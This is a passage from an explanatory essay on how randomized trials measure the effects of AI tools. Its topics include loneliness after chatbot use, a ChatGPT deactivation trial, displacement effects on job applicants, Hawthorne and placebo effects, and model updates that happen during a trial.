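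This is the most direct evidence that daily personal conversations with a chatbot can make ordinary people lonelier. But with so many participants, even a difference of about 0.05 SD would probably be statistically significant, so the harm may be small. Some of it could also have come from the instruction itself. People who have to find something personal to discuss every day for a month may dwell on problems they would otherwise have forgotten, and might have done the same with a diary.

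In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, University of British Columbia researchers report on 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, each student messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged a randomly chosen fellow student or kept a journal. The chatbot eased negative moods, but only the students who messaged another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person.

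A fellow student is a demanding comparison for a chatbot, because in ordinary life nobody provides a lonely student with a willing stranger to message. The real alternative may be an evening alone, and compared with that, a chatbot that eases bad moods could still be worth having.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, however, De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This need not conflict with the French result, since a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without giving them anyone to spend time with.

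In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But a simple comparison of two groups this small has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as most of those in this section.

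### Apps built to improve well-being

The results are better for apps that try to change what people do away from the screen. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such app, Flourish, on 486 undergraduates at three American institutions. Its chatbot asks how the user feels, discusses it briefly and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or taking a walk. They randomly assigned students to either a waiting list or the app, with instructions to use it at least twice a week.

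After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings such as calm. Their scores for negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. Most of these students weren't ill to begin with, so they had less room to improve on those measures. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and somewhat faster with the app.

The evidence for each of these gains is fairly weak. Tests of whether the two groups diverged over time gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 for positive feelings, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, so none would meet the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing something. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement or a sense of being supported could explain some of the benefit. Two of them work for Flourish's maker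 and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a larger trial in Mexico, which randomly gave some of 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress access to an AI mental-health app. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, and the women also slept better and missed less work. The researchers found no evidence of harm, and women with the app were more likely to seek ordinary psychotherapy.

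Most of the women used the app much less after the first month, but the benefits lasted, apparently because they kept up practices they had learned from it, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026). A company that judged the app by how many users returned would have thought it was failing. The trial is good evidence for this app among distressed women, but it provides little evidence about general assistants not designed to treat distress.

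### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Most people use assistants for practical tasks, which trials of companionship and therapy barely cover. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 per cent of whom used it most often for productivity. The researchers asked 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day.

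The one-day group follows a design from research on social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Because both groups give something up, participants are less likely to guess what the researchers expect of them, or to quit because they were given the less interesting assignment.

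A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the reported p-values. A plus sign means the outcome was higher in the group that stopped using AI services for 14 days.

| Outcome | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
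|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | +0.03 to +0.34 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | +0.02 to +0.19 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | −0.20 to +0.11 |
| Loneliness, two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Emotional state, two weeks afterwards | +0.08 | −0.07 to +0.22 |

Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces small everyday interactions with other people. When participants described how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Another 19 per cent said they sought more interaction generally, but 42 per cent reported little or no change. The explanation is plausible, but the statistical analysis linking extra contact to reduced loneliness was exploratory.

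#### How far to trust the result

Both loneliness intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. They also overlap so much that there is no reason to think the benefit grew after people went back to AI. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one about a third that size. When a trial detects an effect much smaller than it was designed for, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too large.

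All the outcomes except AI use were self-reported, and participants knew whether they had been told to stop for a day or a fortnight. The follow-up gives some reason to worry about this. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported using AI considerably less than the control group reported. But in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants chose to share, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records are too imprecise to show that anyone misreported, but people who had just taken a break from AI might well overstate how much it had changed them, and might do the same when asked about loneliness. On the other hand, if participants had simply been giving flattering answers, they should have reported a better emotional state too, and there was no clear improvement.

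Uneven dropout is another possible source of bias. In the 14-day group, where the bonus for abstaining was $80, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, where the bonus was $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group, which served as the control, were those whose social lives were going well, the control group would look too lonely. The one-day group would have needed about 37 more people to match the other group's completion rate, and they would have made up 14 per cent of those who finished. They would have had to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than the people who stayed for their absence to explain the whole 0.10 SD effect. That seems unlikely, but a smaller gap could explain part of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for recorded differences between those who stayed and those who left.

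The follow-up result is less certain because only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. But rule-breaking probably hid some of the effect of stopping, since about a fifth of those who completed the 14-day condition used AI at some point during it.

The finding on working time shows very little about how useful ChatGPT was to participants. They worked about as many hours without it, but the trial did not measure how much they got done. An accountant who works 40 hours a week with or without AI may finish fewer accounts without it, or do them less well. Participants could also have postponed awkward tasks for two weeks, until they had the assistant back. The trial was better able to detect the social harms of AI than its practical benefits, so it can't show whether people would be better off giving up AI, and Zhao and colleagues don't recommend that they do.

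The ChatGPT trial's lack of a clear effect on emotional state is also weak evidence that there was no effect. Allcott and colleagues found that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, as Reason (2025) points out. Unlike those experiments, the ChatGPT trial was too small to measure effects of this size, and its interval easily includes an improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook.

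### What a payment to abstain measures

Deactivation experiments have to pay people to stop using a chat assistant, and the smallest payment a person would accept measures how much they value it. Economists call this amount "willingness to accept". A user who would stop for $60 but not for $50 values everything they would lose at between $50 and $60. That includes benefits a questionnaire might miss, such as finishing work early or being able to ask a question at midnight. The amount people would pay to get the product can differ, because it depends more on how much money they have. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) argues that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already have.

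Researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. They estimated from the share who said yes to each amount that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this comes to $172 billion a year, far more than people spend on these products.

Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less. The average is much higher because a minority value AI very highly. About 12 per cent refused even $500, and since the calculation counts each of them at $500, they contribute about $60 to the average, or nearly half of it. Nobody had to give up AI, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money carelessly.

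Researchers can back the question with real money, as *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) did in a survey about Instagram. Respondents said which of a list of cash offers they would accept to leave Instagram for a month. The researchers then randomly picked 1% of respondents and one offer for each. If the respondent had accepted that offer, the researchers paid it in return for a month off Instagram. Because the offer is chosen at random, respondents can't raise their payment by asking for more than they really want, and doing so may make them miss an offer they would have been glad to take.

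Zhao and colleagues admitted only people willing to give up AI for a fixed $40 a week, or about $170 a month. Most users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey would presumably have accepted that price, but the people who believe they benefit most from AI would not. The trial therefore can't show what those people would gain or lose by stopping. METR had the same problem with programmers who refused to work without AI.

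### When the price and the well-being scores disagree

A person can demand a high price to give up ChatGPT and still feel less lonely without it. This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a freelance translator earns an extra $300 a month with AI but is slightly lonelier because she no longer rings a colleague about difficult phrases. She may know this and prefer the money. Her price for giving up AI reflects everything she thinks she gains and loses by using it, while a loneliness scale measures only one of those effects.

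But she may also misjudge the bargain. If she has used AI for years, she can't easily tell how lonely she would be without it, just as METR's programmers couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that people may come to want a companion more as they enjoy it less, which would raise their price without any increase in benefit. Her price may also reflect the disadvantage of being the only translator without AI, just as students' prices for their TikTok accounts probably reflected the fear of missing out.

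One way to find out whether people misjudge a product is to ask them to price it again after they have lived without it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with Facebook users who left the site for four weeks before the American midterm elections of 2018. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved and they became less politically polarized, but they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it, which suggests that their original prices overstated what it was worth to them. But a weaker habit could also explain these changes, even if they had learned nothing about Facebook's benefits.

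The same test would be informative for AI, and it could easily produce the opposite result. Someone who spends a month writing every report without ChatGPT may find they can do without it, or they may ask for twice as much money to give it up again.

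## Effects on people who were not given the AI

A translator who wins more work because she uses AI may be taking it from translators who don't. Their losses make the benefit of AI look larger than it is if they are in the control group, and go unmeasured if they are outside the study.

Trials normally assume no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends on whether that person has the AI and not on who else has it. Random assignment does not make this assumption true. If it holds, each person has only two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes can estimate the AI's effect. Otherwise, each person in a trial of n people has a separate potential outcome for each of the 2ⁿ ways the AI could have been assigned.

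### Contamination, shared learning and displacement

Contamination, in which people in the control group use AI themselves, pulls the estimate towards zero. Dividing by the difference in uptake, as in the school example, partly corrects for this. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending control participants laptops that block AI sites, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people admit to breaking the rules. Some also remove rule-breakers from the data, which is riskier. If mostly people who find the task hard cheat, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes AI look less useful than it is. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the think tank Center for Global Development, warns that many trials may end up comparing the AI that researchers hand out with AI that people have quietly adopted on their own.

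People can also learn from AI users without using the AI themselves, as Kenyan clinicians may have done by talking to colleagues who had AI Consult. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of an office's 20 support agents get an assistant and each solves 6 more problems a day. The other ten pick up some of its better answers from them and each solve 2 more. The two groups differ by 4 problems per agent, so researchers would estimate that the assistant added 10 × 4 = 40 solved problems a day, when it added 10 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 80. The usual correction for uptake wouldn't help, because nobody in the control group used the assistant. Bad habits can spread the same way, and then the comparison understates the harm.

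Displacement, by contrast, inflates the estimated benefit. If users gain in ways that harm the control group, that group does worse than it would have if no one had the AI, which widens the gap between the groups.

An ordinary trial can't distinguish between several explanations for a 5-point gap between AI users and the control group. AI may have raised users' results by 5 points and affected nobody else. It may have raised them by 8 while the control group gained 3 by learning from the users. Or it may have left users' results unchanged on balance and lowered the control group's by 5.

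Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to choose the unit of randomization based on how effects spread. If teachers share lesson plans, for example, researchers should randomize whole schools rather than classes. The trial in Sierra Leone compared classes within the same school, so any good ideas that passed between teachers would have made Gemini look less effective than it was.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

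Displacement can make a trial misleading even when its estimate is correct. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 2,000 similar jobs, so each has a 20 per cent chance. A company gives 100 randomly chosen applicants an AI tool that writes better applications and makes them 1.5 times as likely as non-users to get a job. About 30 of the 100 find jobs, compared with about 20 in a control group of the same size. The company truthfully announces that its tool raises an applicant's chances from 20 to 30 per cent.

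Employers hire 2,000 people whether or not some applicants use the AI. The users' ten extra jobs would otherwise have gone to the other 9,900 applicants, whose chances of being hired each fall by about 0.1 percentage points. No trial with a control group of realistic size could detect such a small loss, and nearly everyone who suffers it is outside the trial.

The advantage shrinks as the tool spreads. Let s be the share of applicants who have it, and q the chance of a job without it. Users then have a chance of 1.5q, and since a fifth of all applicants get jobs,

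$$1.5q\,s + q\,(1-s) = 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{0.2}{1+0.5s}.$$

| Share of applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it | Gain a trial would find | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10 points | 2,000 |
| 50% | 24% | 16% | 8 points | 2,000 |
| 90% | 20.7% | 13.8% | 7 points | 2,000 |
| 100% | 20% | (nobody left) | – | 2,000 |

Once everyone has the tool, each applicant's chance of getting a job is back to 20 per cent. Yet a trial run when 90 per cent of applicants had it would still find a gain of about 7 points, almost entirely because the chances of those without it had fallen well below 20 per cent. Each applicant would have good reason to pay for the tool, although applicants as a group would get no extra jobs. The college students who wanted TikTok gone from their campus but kept using it were in a similar position.

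This result depends on the number of jobs staying fixed. If better applications helped employers find people they would otherwise have missed, they might hire more of them or put them in more suitable jobs. Standard economic models of unemployment also predict that employers create more jobs when people search harder, in which case nobody has to lose out.

### A two-stage experiment in France

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested a non-AI programme for effects on people who were not offered its help. The French government paid private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had gone at least six months without stable work. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery decided which market would offer help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible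 job seekers. A second lottery decided which individuals in each market got the offer.

An ordinary trial has two groups to compare, but this one has three. Call job seekers with an offer T, job seekers without an offer in places where others had one U, and job seekers in places with no offers at all C. Leaving out the adjustments for age, education and so on, the researchers estimated

$$y = \alpha + \beta ZP + \delta P,$$

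where y is 1 if the person found a long-term job, P is 1 in any place with offers, and Z is 1 for a person who got one. The average is α for group C, α + δ for group U and α + δ + β for group T, so each comparison isolates a different effect. The results below are for people who were out of work at the start, eight months later. The intervals follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Change in chance of a long-term job | 95% interval |
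|---|---|---|---|
| T − U (β) | The result of an ordinary trial | +2.5 points | +0.1 to +4.9 |
| U − C (δ) | The effect on people without an offer | −2.1 points | −4.6 to +0.4 |
| T − C (β + δ) | The gain from an offer, compared with having no programme | +0.3 points | −1.9 to +2.5 |

Researchers who looked only at places with the programme would have reported a gain of 2.5 points. On these estimates, most of that gap arose because job seekers who were not offered the programme did worse than they would have done if it had not been introduced in their area.

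The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not strong. The interval for U − C includes zero, and the effect was clear only among men, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. Displacement also didn't detectably grow as more people got offers, but eligible graduates were only about a fifth of young job seekers, so raising the share with offers from 25 to 75 per cent meant fewer than 10 extra offers per 100 competitors. The most persuasive detail is that displacement was worst where jobs were scarcest. J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, puts the loss there at 7.7 points.

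People who took up the help gained from it, though their advantage had disappeared within a year. Fewer than half of the unemployed people who were offered the help enrolled, and those who didn't enrol faced the same tougher competition as people without an offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found long-term jobs because of the programme and 48 other people missed out on one. The difference of 12 could easily be due to chance. If the researchers had ignored displacement, they would have counted 57 extra jobs and no losses.

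Few AI trials, if any, use a two-stage design. CGD counts 739 AI-related studies among about 10,200 entered in two economics and development registries from 2019 to mid-2026. But the best-known trials in schools, clinics and workplaces assigned AI to people or groups without varying how many others around them had it.

The design needs many places that barely affect one another. France had such places, since only 17 per cent of the eligible young people who found work had to move for it. An AI experiment could use hospitals, with a first lottery deciding what share of each hospital's doctors get an assistant. Online freelancing is much harder to divide, because programmers in Lagos and Warsaw may bid for the same job.

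### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence on how applicants' use of AI affects other applicants comes from Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for short jobs and send each employer a brief letter. Writing a good letter used to take time, so employers could treat the effort as a signal of ability.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates how much employers valued tailored cover letters. Before chatbots, a letter one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where the bids studied ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it predicted who would complete the job successfully. Once many applicants could generate letters with AI, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and the letters stopped predicting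 successful work. Applicants who still wrote their own letters therefore lost a way to stand out.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, study the change more closely. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote the letter for them. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply then weakened by 52 per cent overall, by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT, which anyone could use privately, so the 36 per cent isn't purely a loss to people who avoided AI. But it suggests that employers began to discount good letters in general.

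Access to the tool itself seemed to raise a worker's chance of a reply by about 5 per cent, though that result is not robust to modest violations of the parallel-trends assumption. Even a firm estimate would be little guide to the effect on workers as a group, because the comparison, like the Danish one, misses any harm that falls equally on people with and without access. In a simulation in an earlier draft of the paper, workers with the tool got more jobs and workers without it got fewer, as in the example of the 10,000 applicants. The researchers have not measured such losses directly, but they found no visible change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in pay, as one would expect if the tool mainly affected who got the work.

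#### Who gains when letters mean less

Galdin and Silbert simulate a market in which cover letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, while the total number of hires falls by only 1.5 per cent. These figures are predictions from a model fitted to data from before chatbots, not observed outcomes.

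A worker's visible record, including reputation on the site, is a poor substitute for a cover letter, since in the model it explains only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Cui, Dias and Ye found that employers nevertheless relied on it more, as the link between reputation and replies grew 22 per cent stronger. The stable completion rate is mildly reassuring about the quality of the people hired, but completed work can still be mediocre. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, who had little to offer besides their letters.

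Applicants who write their own cover letters may sometimes benefit when others use AI. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't win them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This can help applicants only if recruiters can tell that they wrote their own letters, and employers on Freelancer.com had no reliable way to do so.

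The tool did save its users time. They submitted more than three-quarters of its letters within a minute of clicking the button, and workers who send dozens of bids a month may value the time saved even if the tool doesn't win them more work.

### Customers, colleagues and rivals

Researchers have mostly studied effects on non-users when the AI was meant to help those people. The Kenyan and Swedish medical trials followed patients who never used the AI themselves, and the experiment at Alibaba tracked customers as well as the agents who served them. There is much less evidence on people who work or study alongside users, or compete with them. A Kenyan shop that did well with the AI mentor's advice may have drawn customers from the shop next door, but its higher profits don't show whether the other shop was worse off. Zhao and colleagues found that people spent more time with others after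 giving up AI, but they did not ask those friends and colleagues whether they were better off.

Such effects could well be positive. A programmer who learns from an AI how to automate a tedious check can show a colleague once, and then both can use the technique for years. If enough colleagues pick it up, they may gain more in total than the programmer did. One person can use a technique, unlike a job, without taking it from anyone else. An improvement can also both help and harm someone else. A pupil who learns fractions from an AI tutor may explain them to a friend, and then push that friend down the ranking if the school gives top marks to a fixed share of the class.

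Giving AI to everyone in a school or company may do more good than a trial suggests if the main spillover is that users share techniques with people who weren't given it, but it may do much less if people are competing for a fixed number of places.

### Effects that reach everyone

An ordinary trial cannot detect effects that reach both groups equally. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests. Suppose a company gives AI to half of its programmers, and the extra code makes every review take three days instead of one. The programmers without AI also wait three days, so comparing the two groups shows no delay, even though everyone's work reaches customers later. Researchers could find the delay by comparing teams that have their own reviewers and different shares of programmers with AI.

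Recruiters face a similar problem. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says an employer on Freelancer.com receives about 60 applications within a few minutes. Cui, Dias and Ye saw no large increase in applications after the site introduced its tool, but the site limits how many bids each worker can make in a month, and most job boards don't. Cui, Dias and Ye also cite a LinkedIn report that applications there rose 45 per cent in a year, which many people attribute to AI. If recruiters respond by reading each application less carefully, applicants who don't use AI suffer too.

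AI could also make people's ideas more alike. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot how to promote a university shop, and it gives nearly all of them the same sensible plan. Markers who score the answers one at a time would find that AI had raised the average score. But the shop would have only one good plan to choose from, and might have preferred 100 uneven answers that included a brilliant one. Researchers can partly check for this by measuring how similar the answers are within each group, as well as how good they are. There is a related effect in the Freelancer.com data, where the weakest letter-writers gained the most from the tool, which would narrow the differences between letters.

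## Whether a result holds outside the trial: Hawthorne effects, changing models and other settings

A school that buys an AI tutor after reading about a successful trial won't have researchers following its pupils' progress. It will probably get a newer model than the one in the trial, and its teachers may be less keen than those who agreed to take part. Any of these differences can make the tutor more or less helpful than it was in the trial, even if the trial's random assignment was sound and nobody in the control group used the tutor.

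### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

From 1924 to 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. In the version many textbooks give, output rose after every change, even when the rooms got dimmer, because the women were responding to the attention rather than the light. The Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from being studied, is named after this story.

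Most scholars believed the data were lost until Levitt and List (2009) found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Their analysis, *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, suggests how the legend could have arisen. Staff changed the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every new lighting level began on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when nobody had changed the lamps, because the women always produced very little on Saturdays.

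In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to about 10 per cent above its starting level and fell back when the experiments paused for the summer, as it would if taking part in an experiment raised output. In the second year the engineers varied the light in only one room, but output rose in the other two as well. It fell in all three the following summer, so the summer drop probably had little to do with the experiments.

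Levitt and List did find two faint signs of a Hawthorne effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during experiments, but the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. The women also responded more to lamplight, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in lamplight raised output by less than 1 per cent.

### How much being studied matters

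*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) gathered 19 studies designed to measure the effect, nearly all in health research. Some tested whether answering questions about a behaviour changes it, and others whether people act differently when they know someone is watching. The 14 studies that could be pooled gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (interval 1.06 to 1.30), which would raise the share of people doing something from 50 to 54 per cent. The five randomized trials among them gave an odds ratio of 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which could easily be chance.

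The studies' results varied so much that the average means little. McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect, and suspect that researchers mostly invoke it afterwards to explain disappointing results. A companion paper, *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014), proposes its title as a replacement for the term.

Being studied also matters less in a randomized trial than it would have at Hawthorne, because researchers study both groups. If being studied adds 2 points to everyone's test score, the difference between the groups stays the same. But when people already do better because they are being studied, the treatment can have less to improve. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination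 rose in both groups while public health data showed a decline, which made them wonder whether the trial itself had encouraged people. The same could happen in a trial of a clinical assistant if clinicians, with or without AI, write better notes because they know physicians will read them.

### Effects that differ between the groups

Influences that reach only one group are a bigger problem, because they change the estimate directly. Pupils may work hard with a tool for a few weeks because it is new. This novelty effect fades, as the mood advantage of relationship-seeking chatbots partly did within a month. People who expect AI to help may try harder or feel more confident, whatever the AI does. They may also guess what the researchers hope to hear and say it, which changes only their questionnaire answers.

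The control group can react to the trial too. Some people work harder to show they can manage without the new tool, which hides some of its benefit. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Others get discouraged because they weren't given the tool, which makes it look better than it is.

In the invented school district whose AI tutor appeared to raise scores by 3 points, the tutor itself may have added 1 point and its novelty another, while disappointment lowered the control group's scores by 1 point. Or the tutor may have added 5 points while extra effort raised the control group's scores by 2. The district would see the same 3-point gap in both cases, but in the first it should expect a gain of only 1 point once the novelty has worn off.

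### When the AI does nothing

Drug trials control for the effects of patients' expectations by giving the control group a placebo. A chatbot has no convincing placebo, because users can tell whether it answers their questions. Researchers can hide which of two models a person is using, but that compares two AIs, as in an A/B test, rather than AI with no AI. Penda's AI Consult would be easier to fake, with a light that always showed green, but this would falsely reassure clinicians when they made mistakes.

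Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore tested expectation separately, by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments, on 369 and 100 people. Some participants were told that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty, but everyone actually got the same treatment. Those who believed an AI was helping them expected to do better, and in the second experiment they still thought afterwards that they had, but their error rates did not change significantly.

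This optimism is hard to dispel. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen, half of the time with a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace. They told about half of the participants that the AI had worsened other people's performance and raised their stress. On average, participants still credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers in 200. They actually got between one and two more right with it, and responded 7 milliseconds faster (604 against 611).

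Those small gains may not come from expectation. They were no larger among people who said afterwards that they had believed in the AI than among those who hadn't, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster from the first half of the session to the second.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was steadying the cursor, or that a sensor under the left hand was adjusting it to their pulse and sweat. None of the students suspected a trick, and their expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their speed, accuracy and ratings of effort did not change detectably, though in interviews many described the fake predictive AI as smoother or faster.

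So expectation seems to affect what people believe about their performance much more than the performance itself. METR's programmers, who wrongly thought that AI had sped them up, fit this pattern. Expectation is therefore more likely to distort a trial that measures loneliness or satisfaction by questionnaire than one that measures exam scores. But the sham experiments lasted minutes and used tasks in which extra effort makes little difference. Over a school term, a pupil who believes in an AI tutor might do twice as much homework, an effect that those experiments could not detect.

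### What the remedies remove

Researchers can't blind people to a chatbot, but they can remove some of the other differences between the groups.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same software without AI for the control group | Effects of new devices, exercises and extra practice time | Excitement about the AI itself |
| Same training for both groups | Effects of the training and the trainers' attention | Enthusiasm or disappointment once people learn their group |
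| Assessors who don't know who had AI | The assessors' own hopes and prejudices | Changes in how participants behave |
| A token treatment for the control group | Some disappointment, and some guessing about the study's purpose | Belief that the full treatment is better |
| Outcomes from routine records | Answers meant to please the researchers | Novelty, and changes in what people record |
| Long follow-up | Effects that fade as novelty wears off | Bias from people dropping out |

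The maths platform trial in Tennessee used the same software in both groups, and the trial of giving up ChatGPT had its control group spend one day without AI as a token treatment. If a single day away from ChatGPT has some effect, subtracting it makes the effect of two weeks look smaller. Some routine records, such as end-of-term exams and payslips, are hard to inflate, but the clinical notes that reviewers later graded could contain text from AI Consult.

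Google's team in Sierra Leone used several of these remedies. *Teaching with Gemini* explains that teachers attended the training before the lottery, so the trainers couldn't favour either group. The firm that scored the tests did not know which pupils had used Gemini, and the researchers told their monitors to stay out of classrooms unless a device needed fixing.

Enthusiasm may still have affected the results. Many teachers taught both Gemini classes and ordinary ones, and may have put more effort into the lessons they found more exciting. In focus groups, teachers said that pupils rushed to class for Gemini sessions and asked for more time. That is encouraging, but nine weeks is too short to tell whether pupils' enthusiasm would last a year.

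### Whether expectation should be removed at all

Some researchers would include the effect of users' expectations in the estimate, because people who use ChatGPT at home know that it is AI and have hopes for it. An estimate that excluded this effect would describe a situation that never occurs. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice as dependent on the research question, since expectations can be either a nuisance or a normal part of using AI.

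If pupils practise more because they like the idea of AI, they still learn more, and a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor can count that as a benefit. But it should do so only if the benefit will last and doesn't depend on the trial's special status, such as researchers from Google taking an interest in the class. If the benefit comes mostly from the label, a cheaper product with the same label would do as much good. A company that claims its model teaches better than a rival's needs a trial in which pupils don't know which model they are using.

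### When the model changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI system can change during a trial. On 18 November 2025, six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, the Gemini app switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro, which pupils used for the last three weeks. Google's team had decided to let updates happen as they would in any classroom, because it wanted evidence about the product that schools get.

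The update didn't invalidate the comparison with ordinary lessons, since every Gemini class switched at the same time. But the gain of 0.258 SD came from a mix of two models, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. Suppose gains add up from week to week. The result would then fit two equally good models, each producing 0.258 SD in nine weeks. It would also fit a newer model that was twice as effective per week, in which case nine weeks of the old model would have produced about 0.19 SD and nine weeks of the new one about 0.39 SD.

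Uneven updates are worse, because people in the same group then receive different treatments. This happens if some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, or if early recruits finish before the update and late ones start after it. Paskov and colleagues consider this the challenge most specific to AI, because a provider can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters without telling anyone. The risk grows with the length of the study.

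Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to fix the model version, and several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want companies to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Reporting rules for medical AI trials already cover updates, and the rules for trial protocols require researchers to plan for them. Fixing the version makes the result easier to interpret, but the product tested may no longer be on sale when the study ends. For a school deciding what to buy, Google's choice to let the model change seems reasonable, provided that the researchers record exactly when it changed.

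### What an old trial says about a new model

Even when a trial keeps the model fixed, that model is usually out of date by the time the results appear. The last patient visits in the Kenyan trial were in July 2025, and the results came out in the summer of 2026. By then, OpenAI had released much stronger models than GPT-4o, the model tested. The trial's estimates are best read as a reference point for mid-2025. Researchers can rerun a benchmark of questions on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a trial requires new participants. One practitioner made this complaint to Paskov and colleagues after reviewers asked for tests of other models.

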